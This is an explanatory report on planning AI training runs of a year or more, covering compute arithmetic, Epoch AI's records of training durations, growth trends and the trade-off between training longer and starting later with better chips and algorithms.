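# Planning AI training runs of a year or more: preparation, lead times and likely durations

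## What a training run is and what has to be planned

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. For the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, many thousands of specialised chips work on one run together, day and night, for weeks or months. The largest runs so far have mostly lasted about three months. No developer has publicly described a run of a year or more for a frontier language model, meaning one of the largest of its day. (Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, counts a language model as frontier if it ranked among the five largest by computation when it came out.)

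A developer could in principle keep a training run going for a year or longer. It would have to commit to a site, chips and a method well before the start, then keep most of those choices throughout the run while its rivals adopted newer chips and methods.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and checkpoints

A neural network of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the input is text (often images and audio as well) cut into short pieces called tokens, and the task is to predict what comes next. The software compares a batch of predictions with the tokens that followed, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it, then repeats the process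 with the next batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of general information but does not yet work well as a product.

Further training, known as post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers typically alternate between this kind of training and tests until the model meets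 their specifications. The length of this stage is therefore harder to fix in advance than that of pretraining, which ends when the model has trained on the planned amount of data. Published figures may cover different stages. Epoch AI's database, for example, lists the compute used for later fine-tuning in a separate column.

The software saves checkpoints throughout the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters and of the optimiser, the part of the program that keeps running averages to set the size and direction of each adjustment. When a chip fails and training stops, the engineers load the latest checkpoint and continue, losing only the steps since it was saved. A training run is one continuous effort to train one model, however many times the engineers restart it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *The longest training run*, an Epoch AI essay about how long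 training should last, said that developers can also resume from a checkpoint with an improved learning method.

### How much compute a year buys

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on it. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Four quantities determine the total:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

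Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet, in FLOP per second. It depends on the number format, because a chip processes shorter, less precise numbers faster. Utilisation is the share of that peak that training uses. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the main reasons it stays well below 100%: chips wait for data from memory, they wait for one another across the network, and not every calculation splits neatly into parallel parts. That guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs.

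A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second at 40% utilisation. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run yields about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 365-day run yields 1.3 × 10²⁷. If utilisation were 30% or 50%, the 90-day figure would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ or 3.9 × 10²⁶, a much smaller change than extending the run to a year.

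So running the same chips for a year instead of three months gives four times the compute without a larger grid connection. By Epoch AI's formula, which starts from 700 watts per H100 and adds servers and cooling, the cluster in the example draws up to about 138 megawatts however long the run lasts. The electricity bill does grow, because the energy consumed rises from about 0.3 to 1.2 terawatt-hours. The chips are also unavailable for other work for nine more months.

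A developer can do the same training with fewer chips by running them for longer, so length matters most to a developer that cannot get more hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site were used for one run at the same 40%, it would finish the year-long run in about 24 days. Lengthening a run also soon becomes harder to repeat. Going from three months to a year quadruples the compute from the same chips, but quadrupling it again would take a four-year run.

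The extra compute has to go somewhere, too. For language models, Epoch AI uses a second rule of thumb that needs no information about hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four to work out the adjustments. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. By this rule, the 90-day run in the example could train a model of 1 trillion parameters on about 52 trillion tokens, and the year-long run could train one of 2 trillion parameters on about 105 trillion. Other splits between parameters and tokens are possible, but a longer run means a larger model, more data, or both, and planners have to prepare for that before the run starts.

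### Why forecasters count the days

Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute used to train large models since 2018. In the trends it fitted, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips per run by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. These factors multiply, so Epoch AI compared their logarithms to work out each one's share. Utilisation improved by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI left it out of the split. When Epoch AI narrowed the sample from the ten largest models to the five largest, the share from the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

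If runs had not grown longer, the other two factors would have multiplied compute by about 2.4 a year instead of about 3.6. This matters for forecasts because runs may stop getting longer, and developers would then need more chips to keep compute growing at the old pace. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* argues that very long runs lose out to runs that start later with better chips and algorithms, and Epoch AI's updated estimate puts the limit on run length at about nine months.

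Counting FLOP leaves out improvements in method. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls because methods get better. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3, with a range from 2 to 6. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the 90-day run in the example used methods one year newer, its 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the old methods. That is nearly three quarters of the year-long run's effective compute if that run keeps the old methods to the end.

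The factor of 3 is less certain than the hardware figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the measured gain might come from better data rather than new algorithms. The source of the gain matters when planning a long run, because engineers can add better data to a run already under way far more easily than they can change its architecture.

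### Four clocks

Statements about how long a model took to train often confuse four spans of time. Lead time runs from the decision to train the model to the start of the main run, the full-scale run that the experiments and rehearsals prepare for. Project time runs from the same decision to the model's release. Calendar duration is the number of days from the first day of the main run to the last, including stoppages. Active training time is calendar duration minus the stoppages and any time spent on training that the developer later discarded.

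Suppose a laboratory decides on 1 January 2027 to train a model. It starts the main run on 1 July 2028, finishes it on 30 June 2029 and releases the model on 1 October 2029. The chips are idle for a total of 20 days during the run. The training also goes wrong twice, and the engineers return to an earlier checkpoint each time, losing another 15 days of work in total.

| Clock | What it covers in the example | Length |
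|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 1 January 2027 to 1 July 2028 | 18 months |
| Calendar duration | 1 July 2028 to 30 June 2029 | 365 days |
| Active training time | the same days, less 20 idle and 15 discarded | 330 days |
| Project time | 1 January 2027 to 1 October 2029 | 33 months |

The compute estimate also depends on which measure of duration is used. On the cluster described above, the chips work for 345 of the 365 days and perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 330 days of active training time account for 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and only these went into the finished model. Someone who knew only the start and end dates would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some utilisation figures are already averaged over the whole run, including stoppages, so subtracting the idle days counts them twice and makes the estimate too low.

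Authors use these terms differently. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses "lead time" for the span from planning a model to deploying it, which is project time in the table. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens this span by about a year. However, most of the evidence for that guess concerns waits for chips, buildings and power plants, which occur before the main run begins.

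### The steps of preparation

A developer preparing a run of a year or more has eight jobs to do. These overlap, but each depends on decisions made in earlier ones.

1. The developer chooses how long the main run should last, which together with the number of chips settles the compute.
2. It secures a site, electricity and chips, a step that takes almost no time if it can rent a small cluster and typically one to two years if it has to build a data centre, by Epoch AI's estimates.
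3. Its staff collect and clean the training data, of which a longer run usually needs more.
4. Researchers settle the recipe (the architecture, the mix of data, the optimiser and the schedules) with small experiments, and use them to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.
5. Engineers rehearse with one or more trial runs, large enough to bring out faults that small experiments miss.
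6. They get ready for failures by setting aside spare chips, deciding how often to save checkpoints and arranging for people to be on call for the whole period.
7. Managers and researchers agree on what may change during the run, such as the data or the chips, and on who may order a change.
8. The developer works out which safety tests and approvals the model needs before, during and after training, and fits them with everything else into one schedule.

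## How long the largest training runs have lasted

The fullest public record of training durations is a table that Epoch AI keeps, with about 185 models published between June 2010 and July 2025. Most of them trained for less than a month. Only 15 trained for 90 days or more, and none for as long as a year. The table below lists four of the largest language models in Epoch AI's table and five models with longer runs. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows how long the same amount of computation would have taken at the average speed of Grok 3's training run, which used the most compute of any in Epoch AI's table.

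| Model | Developer | Published | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Same compute at Grok 3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 13 days |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face, BigScience | July 2022 | 117 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.3 hours |
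| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG AI Research | July 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 17 hours |
| xTrimoPGLM (biology) | Tsinghua University, BioMap Research | July 2023 | 163 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 hours |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 23 hours |
| OpenAI Five (plays a video game) | OpenAI | December 2019 | 296 | 6.7 × 10²² | 25 minutes |

The longest runs took place on modest hardware. Falcon-180B trained for six months, twice as long as Grok 3, but used about one ninetieth of the compute, which xAI's cluster could supply in less than a day. BLOOM, EXAONE 4.0 and xTrimoPGLM also trained on far slower clusters than those of the largest companies. These runs show that a team can keep one model in training for four to six months, but they are weaker evidence about a run of that length on 100,000 chips, where many more parts can fail.

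The duration of the very largest runs has barely changed. Six models in the table used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and all six trained for between 89 and 104 days. They are the first four above, Mistral Large (104 days) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (92 days). Grok 3 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and used 17 times as much compute, yet its run was five days shorter. The whole increase in compute came from more chips, faster chips and better use of them.

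### What the number of days covers

Epoch AI defines training time as the time that passes while a model trains, regardless of the number of chips, so ten chips working for one hour count as one hour. Training time includes every stage from pretraining to RL. If a model was fine-tuned from an earlier published model, Epoch does not count the earlier model's training time.

The entries do not always match the definition. The documentation's worked example, Meta's Llama 2 70B, is listed at 1,728 hours, or 72 days. The notes for the same model list 1,720,320 chip-hours of pretraining. Dividing that by the example chip count of 1,000 gives about 1,720 hours, so the 72 days appear to cover pretraining alone.

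That omission probably matters more for recent models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, describes how companies used large amounts of compute to improve models after pretraining, until the costs of the two stages were becoming comparable. A model could spend three months in pretraining and several more in RL, and a published figure for pretraining would leave out the time spent on RL. Epoch AI's table has only one column for duration, so a reader cannot separate the stages.

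Not all the figures come from developers. Transformer reports that leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The 95 days in Epoch AI's table is the middle of that range. An error of five days either way would hardly matter to a planner, but the range itself comes from a leak rather than from OpenAI.

Epoch AI lists 272 days for DreamerV3, a program that learns to play video games and carry out simulated control tasks. That would make it the second-longest run in the table, but the original paper contradicts the figure. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that each copy of the program was trained on a single A100 chip, and that training a copy to play Minecraft took about nine days. The longest training time listed for any benchmark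 is 16.1 chip-days. The researchers ran the Minecraft training ten times from different random starting points, and those runs total only 89 days.

The Decoder's *Deepmind's "DreamerV3" collects Minecraft diamonds without human data* gives 17 days on one V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, for an older and slower version of the program. Sixteen runs of 17 days add up to exactly 272 days, so the entry may be a total for separate runs, though that is a guess from the arithmetic. One wrong entry among 185 would barely change a fitted trend, but it would matter a good deal to the list of precedents, because without DreamerV3 only one entry is longer than six months.

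That entry is OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, which gives the calendar duration of 296 days. The active training time was close to 180 days, since the paper also reports that the system trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. The team kept changing both the model and the game during training.

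If a year-long run lost time at the same rate as OpenAI Five, 365 days of active training would take about 600 calendar days. That figure is pessimistic, because a laboratory with a settled method should lose much less time than a research project whose game changed every few weeks. The ranking of the longest runs also depends on whether stoppages are counted. By active training time, OpenAI Five at most ties with Falcon-180B, which is listed at 180 days. If those 180 days include long stoppages, this compares active time with calendar time.

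Reported durations can be inconsistent even within one paper. Berner and colleagues later trained a second version from scratch. They date that run from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but a paragraph later they say it took two months.

### A system in training since 2020

Outside Epoch AI's table, there is one well-documented case of training that has lasted for years. KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go and learns from games against itself, which run on volunteers' computers. Its current run, kata1, began on 28 November 2020, according to the project's statistics, and was meant to continue from the end of an earlier run. In 2026 KataGo's developers still called it "the main run" and planned to move it to a different type of network. At one count, KataGo had received about 90 million training games from 1,352 contributors.

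KataGo's kata1 run is a poor precedent for planning a year-long language model run. It keeps producing games, but the network that learns from them changes. In April 2026, KataGo started using a large new network that outside contributors had trained and given to the project. If a training run means one continuous effort to train one model, kata1 is closer to a series of runs that share a growing set of games. It also runs on whatever computers people offer (54 contributors in one recorded week), so nobody has to reserve a cluster for it or give up other uses of expensive chips.

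The length of KataGo's training depends on which run is counted and whether pauses are included. Epoch AI lists 19 days, for a version published in February 2019. The project's next major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, but KataGo's own history gives its length as about five months because training was not continuous over those seven calendar months. The later volunteer run passed five years in November 2025.

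### Two trends

Two of Epoch AI's estimates of how fast durations have grown matter most here, and they describe different groups of models.

The slower trend comes from Emberson (2024), *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, which found that training runs for notable models have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, doubling about every four years. The sample excludes models fine-tuned from an existing base model, whose recorded time would omit most of the training. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has many citations, a large training cost, significant use, state-of-the-art results or historical importance. The sample therefore includes small academic systems for vision, speech and biology as well as the largest commercial models. The trend describes the field as a whole, and someone planning one of the world's largest runs needs a narrower sample.

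The faster estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used the 38 frontier language models released after 2020 that had an estimated training duration. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date. The slope corresponds to training time growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, or doubling about every two years.

Epoch AI used a bootstrap to test how much that factor depended on the particular 38 models in the sample. It drew many new samples at random from the original, with some models repeated and others left out, and fitted the line again each time. The resulting 90% interval is 1.3 to 1.5. This interval covers uncertainty from which models were sampled, but not errors in the recorded durations or changes in the trend since the early years of the sample.

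The trend may have changed. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 (published in 2020) trained for 15 days, DeepMind's Gopher (2021) for 38, Google's PaLM (2022) for 64 and GPT-4 (2023) for 95. Durations in that period grew by well over a factor of 1.4 a year. If they had kept growing by 1.4 a year after GPT-4, a frontier model published in February 2025 would have trained for about 180 days. Grok 3, published that month, trained for 90. Six models over two years are too few to prove that growth has stopped, and a developer may have trained a model for much longer without disclosing it. Still, a single line fitted through the whole period averages a steep rise with a more recent flat stretch.

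Estimates of the growth in training time vary. A comment from Epoch AI under the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* puts it at around 30% a year across notable models over the last decade, while Emberson estimates 20% for what seems to be the same kind of sample. The breakdown of compute growth since 2018 used a factor of 1.53. Any quoted growth rate should therefore specify the models it covers and the starting year.

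### When the trends reach a year

Suppose the largest runs lasted 90 days in February 2025, when Grok 3 came out, and grow by a constant factor *g* each year. The number of years until a run lasts 365 days is then

years = ln(365 / 90) / ln(*g*)

A year is about four times as long as 90 days. If the length of the longest training runs grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would take about 4.2 years to go from 90 days to a year (ln 4.06 / ln 1.4 = 1.40 / 0.336).

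| Yearly growth | Where the factor comes from | Years after February 2025 | First year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Notable models since 2010 | 7.7 | Autumn 2032 |
| 1.3 | Frontier language models, low end of the interval | 5.3 | Mid-2030 |
| 1.4 | Frontier language models, central estimate | 4.2 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.5 | Frontier language models, high end of the interval | 3.5 | Summer 2028 |

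These are publication dates, because both trends use the date a model came out. A year-long training run for a model published in spring 2029 would have to start by spring 2028, or earlier if the developer wanted some months for testing before release.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also projects that frontier runs will reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036, based on durations growing about 1.4-fold a year. The interval is so wide because small differences in the growth rate compound, and a sample of this size can be expected to leave the date uncertain by a few years either way.

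In a second calculation in the same analysis, Epoch AI used training compute to estimate when the typical frontier run will last a year. For each frontier model with a known training duration, it divided training compute by training time to get the hardware's average speed, then multiplied by the number of seconds in a year to get the compute the cluster could have supplied in a full year. This one-year compute has grown by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), while the compute developers actually used has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year (4.1 to 5.6). If these trends continue, actual compute will catch up with one-year compute, and the typical frontier run will then last a year. The central estimate for that date is March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

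Epoch AI had both compute and duration for only 19 of its 42 frontier language models, so the narrow interval is less reassuring than it looks. The line for one-year compute, fitted to those 19, accounts for 63% of the variation among models, compared with 91% for the line for actual compute. The method also assumes that growth continues steadily until runs reach a year.

The agreement on 2029 is partly luck, because one method starts from a longer run and the other starts from a shorter run but has faster growth. Epoch AI's trend for the 38 frontier models reaches 8.6 months, its central estimate of the longest run worth doing, in May 2027. With growth by a factor of 1.4 a year, that puts the trend at about 120 days in February 2025, a third above the 90 days listed for Grok 3, and at a year in spring 2028. Starting from 90 days at the same rate of growth would delay the year-long run by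 about ten months. The calculation based on compute implies that durations grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year (4.8 divided by 3.2), and working back from March 2029 at that rate gives only about 70 days in February 2025.

This is not a forecast that a year-long run will happen in 2029. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions and treats a year as the upper limit. The Epoch AI comment on LessWrong projected nine-month runs by the end of the decade, based on a simple reading of the trend. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that training runs could last two to nine months. If the largest runs stay at about 90 days, as they did from 2023 to early 2025, no run will last a year.

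### How far to trust the record

Few developers publish how long they train their models. Epoch AI's full database, which is much larger than its table of notable models, has a training time for 558 of 3,731 models (15%), according to its documentation. It has training compute for 38% of models and the number of parameters for 64%. Epoch AI says its data depend on what companies, laboratories and researchers make public.

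The table of durations has its largest gaps among recent models from leading developers, which would be the most useful to a planner. OpenAI's last entry is GPT-4, from March 2023, and Google DeepMind's last language model is Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December of that year. Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek do not appear. The only entries from 2025 are Grok 3, EXAONE 4.0 (which used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute) and a weather model that trained for three days. The claim that the largest runs last about three months is therefore based on a handful of models, the newest of which came out in February 2025.

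The definition of a frontier model also varies. The trend of 1.4 a year uses the five largest models at the time of publication, while Epoch AI's page for exploring the data uses the ten largest. The filters described for the two extrapolations are almost the same, yet one extrapolation has 38 models with a known duration and the other has 19. Many durations also look rounded. The table has several entries at exactly 30, 60 and 90 days, which look like "one month", "two months" and "three months" converted into days. Rounding hardly matters for a trend over fifteen years, but it could hide whether runs grew from 90 to 100 days or stayed the same.

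Developers with small clusters, several of them universities or publicly minded research groups, supply many of the long durations in the table, and they train for longer partly because they have fewer chips. Including them makes long runs look more common than they are among companies with large clusters. Two other effects make long runs look rarer than they are. A model enters the table only when its developer publishes it, so a year-long run that began in the autumn of 2025 would not yet appear in September 2026. And where developers report pretraining but leave out RL, the listed duration is too short.

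The record is therefore weak evidence about what the largest companies have done since early 2025. A company could have trained a model for five or six months without the run appearing in the table. The lack of entries does not rule out a secret run of a full year either, though such a run would be a big jump from anything on record. Planners could learn little from a secret run anyway, because its developer has not published how often training stopped, how much work it threw away or what it would do differently. The only run of more than six months with a detailed public account trained OpenAI Five, a network that learned to play a video game. It had about 159 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has some 2,500 times as many.

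## Choosing a length: when starting later beats training longer

A developer that wants a finished model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, but this commits it to older chips and methods. It can also wait for better ones and train for a shorter time. The faster chips and methods improve, the shorter the run should be.

### A calculation from 1999

The basic trade-off is older than large language models. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a long calculation. They assumed that the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today. A researcher who waits s months gets a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the job finishes after

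s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

If a job would take N months on today's machine, waiting one month saves about N × (ln 2)/18, or N/26, months of computing. Waiting therefore finishes the job sooner only if N is more than 26.

A job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year to start it. The new machine is 1.59 times as fast, so the computing takes only 26 months and the job finishes 38 months from now. For a longer job the best wait is longer, but the computing still takes 26 months. On these assumptions, any calculation that would run for more than 26 months finishes sooner if it starts later.

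Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, described the same problem as a race between a group that starts at once and a group that waits for a faster computer. His threshold is also 26 months (2.17 years). He assumed that the group that starts first never upgrades its computer, which he called somewhat unrealistic. That assumption matters a great deal for AI training.

### The same trade-off with a deadline

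Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish. In *The longest training run* (2022), Epoch AI fixed the finishing date T and the budget, and looked for the starting date S that gives the most computation. It assumed that hardware price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, grows smoothly:

H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. (In the earlier formula for the trend in run lengths, *g* was the factor itself.) A run that starts at S uses the chips available on that day until the deadline, so the computation per dollar is

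F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

The derivative with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]. It is zero, and F is at its greatest, when

T − S = 1/g

The formula comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses by starting a day later. The chips improve by a fraction g/365, but the run loses one of its remaining days, which is a thousandth of the training time if 1,000 days remain. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and the two are equal when 1/g years remain. With a doubling time of 18 months, g is 0.46 and 1/g is again 26 months. The best length does not depend on the size of the budget, the present speed of chips or the date of the deadline.

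Real developers seldom have a fixed deadline, and many would wait for a better model. Epoch AI argues that the rule still matters because many laboratories start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the laboratory that releases the model with the most compute will be the one whose run came closest to the best length. The rule therefore applies to developers that want the strongest model on the day of release, though they may not follow it in practice.

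### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

For chips alone, Epoch AI used a doubling time of 2.46 years, which makes g 0.281 and the longest worthwhile run about 3.6 years. But other things also improve while a developer waits.

Algorithms also improve. Epoch AI used Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541. Budgets grow too. The compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31. Better chips accounted for 0.28 of that, and Epoch AI attributed the remaining 1.03 to spending, which means budgets were growing about 2.8-fold a year.

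If the developer cannot change anything once the run has started, the best run length is one divided by the sum of the rates.

| What improves with time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Sum of rates | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
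| Chips and budgets | Yes | Rates do not simply add | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | Rates do not simply add | 10.2 months |

Epoch AI has corrected or extended the essay three times, most recently in May 2026, and some of the text around its table is out of date. The headline limit of 14–15 months matches the scenario that counts only chips and algorithms. The introduction still gives a limit of less than three months for developers that cannot upgrade their hardware, but the corrected table gives 6.5 months. Anyone quoting a figure from the essay should take it from the table and name the scenario.

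### What changes if chips can join the run later

Budgets have the largest effect of the three because they grow fastest. In the cases where the developer adds no chips during the run, it spends its whole budget on the first day and can't use money that arrives later, which gives it a strong reason to wait.

Hardware swapping removes it. Suppose the developer can stop at a checkpoint and resume on a larger cluster, so that new money buys new chips that join the run. If I(S) is the money available at the start and I′(u) the rate at which more arrives at time u, the total computation is

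F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, with u going from S to T

The first term is the work of the original chips, and the integral adds the work of each later batch from its purchase to the deadline. Suppose the developer considers delaying the start by a month to benefit from the money due in that month. Whether or not it waits, that money buys the same chips on the same day and they train until the deadline, so waiting gains nothing from the bigger budget. In the derivative, the terms containing I′ cancel, and the best length returns to 3.6 years, the same as with a constant budget.

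Algorithms complicate this, because the developer chooses most of the recipe at the start and every chip then uses it, including the chips that join later. Epoch AI added this case in May 2026. If the rates for chips, algorithms and budgets are g_H, g_S and g_I, the best length L satisfies

(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + g_S × g_I/(g_I + g_H)² × (e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

This equation has no neat solution, but with the 2022 rates a computer finds L = 10.2 months.

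A growing budget still favours a run shorter than the 1.2 years (14.6 months) implied by chips and algorithms alone, even for a developer that can add chips whenever it likes. Starting earlier adds some months of work on the small initial cluster, but it also ties all the chips added later to an older recipe. In a 10.2-month run at these rates, those later chips do about 40% of the computation.

### The 2025 update

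In 2025 Epoch AI recalculated the case with chips and algorithms, using newer estimates. Alongside its factor of 3 a year for algorithms (range 2 to 6), it took hardware price-performance to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47. The central result is easy to reproduce:

1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years = 8.6 months

Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the trend in the length of frontier runs reaches 8.6 months in about May 2027. The upper end of the interval is a little hard to account for, because the formula gives only 13.1 months even with both rates at the slow end of their ranges. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since an algorithmic factor of just under 1.9 would give 14.2 months.

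Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the update because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. By the equation it published a year later, this only partly justifies the omission. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at a factor of 4 a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. With these figures and the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms, the best length is 6.2 months for Anthropic and 6.6 for OpenAI if chips can be added during the run, and 4.3 and 4.8 months if they can't (this report's arithmetic).

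These lengths are probably somewhat short, because the spending figures cover everything a company does with its chips, including serving customers, and the budget for a single training run may grow more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a lower figure for investment growth, 2.5 times a year, along with 1.5 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms. The product is 11.25, and 1/ln(11.25) years is still only five months for a run with no added chips. The figure of 8.6 months therefore fits best when waiting will not increase the run's budget, for instance because the developer has already signed for a cluster at a set cost.

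### What the wrong length costs

If the best length is 8.6 months, a year-long run may still be only slightly worse, depending on how quickly results worsen as runs get shorter or longer than that.

Suppose two developers with equal budgets both want to finish on 1 July 2029. One trains for 12 months and the other for 8.6, so the first trains 1.40 times as long. The second starts about three and a half months later, and in that time chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of 1.49. The year-long run therefore ends up with 1.40/1.49, or 94%, of the shorter run's effective compute.

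For any length L, the effective compute relative to the best possible is

gL × e^(1 − gL)

where g is now the combined rate for chips and algorithms, 1.399 with Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. The table applies the formula to several lengths. Its last column converts the shortfall into time: how much earlier a developer with the same budget could have reached the same effective compute by training for 8.6 months. All the figures are arithmetic from Epoch AI's two central rates.

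| Length of run | Share of the best effective compute | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 94% | 15 days |
| 8.6 months | 100% | none |
| 12 months | 94% | 16 days |
| 18 months | 70% | 3.1 months |
| 24 months | 46% | 6.6 months |
| 36 months | 17% | 15 months |

A run of 6 to 12 months loses at most about 6% of the effective compute the developer could have had. No one can forecast the two rates precisely enough for that difference to matter, and a practical reason such as the delivery date of the chips could easily outweigh it. By this measure, a year is slightly too long, and a two-year run would lose more than half of that compute.

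The three-month runs on record also look too short by the same measure, since they achieve about a third less than a run of the best length would. Three months would be the best length only if chips and algorithms together improved about 55-fold a year.

### How much depends on the rate of algorithmic progress

Uncertainty about chips hardly affects the best run length. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, going from the low to the high end of Epoch AI's range for hardware improvement shortens the best length from 9.1 to 8.1 months. The rate of algorithmic improvement matters far more. The best length is a year when everything fixed at the start improves by a combined factor of *e*, or 2.72, a year. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, that requires algorithms to improve by a factor of 2.0.

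The next table keeps hardware at 1.35 and varies the algorithmic factor (again arithmetic, with a budget that does not grow).

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length | Share kept by a 12-month run | Share kept by a 24-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 30 months | 72% | 97% |
| 1.5× | 17 months | 95% | 94% |
| 2× | 12.1 months | 100% | 74% |
| 3× | 8.6 months | 94% | 46% |
| 6× | 5.7 months | 70% | 17% |
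| 10× | 4.6 months | 52% | 8% |
| 20× | 3.6 months | 33% | 2% |

Published estimates cover this entire range.

The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, gives two similar figures alongside it, but they support its order of magnitude and not much more. One, about 4 a year, is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The other, an estimate of 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the cost of running models, not of training them. *The Price of Progress* tracks how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls for openly available models, then divides out the fall in hardware prices.

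### The case for a faster rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6 a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. To estimate how much extra compute alone improves capability, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family differ in size but share the same methods and data. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data.

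The result depends heavily on which model family the relationship is taken from. Using the first Llama models gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others but had no good reason to drop it. Their overall range is 1 to 50.

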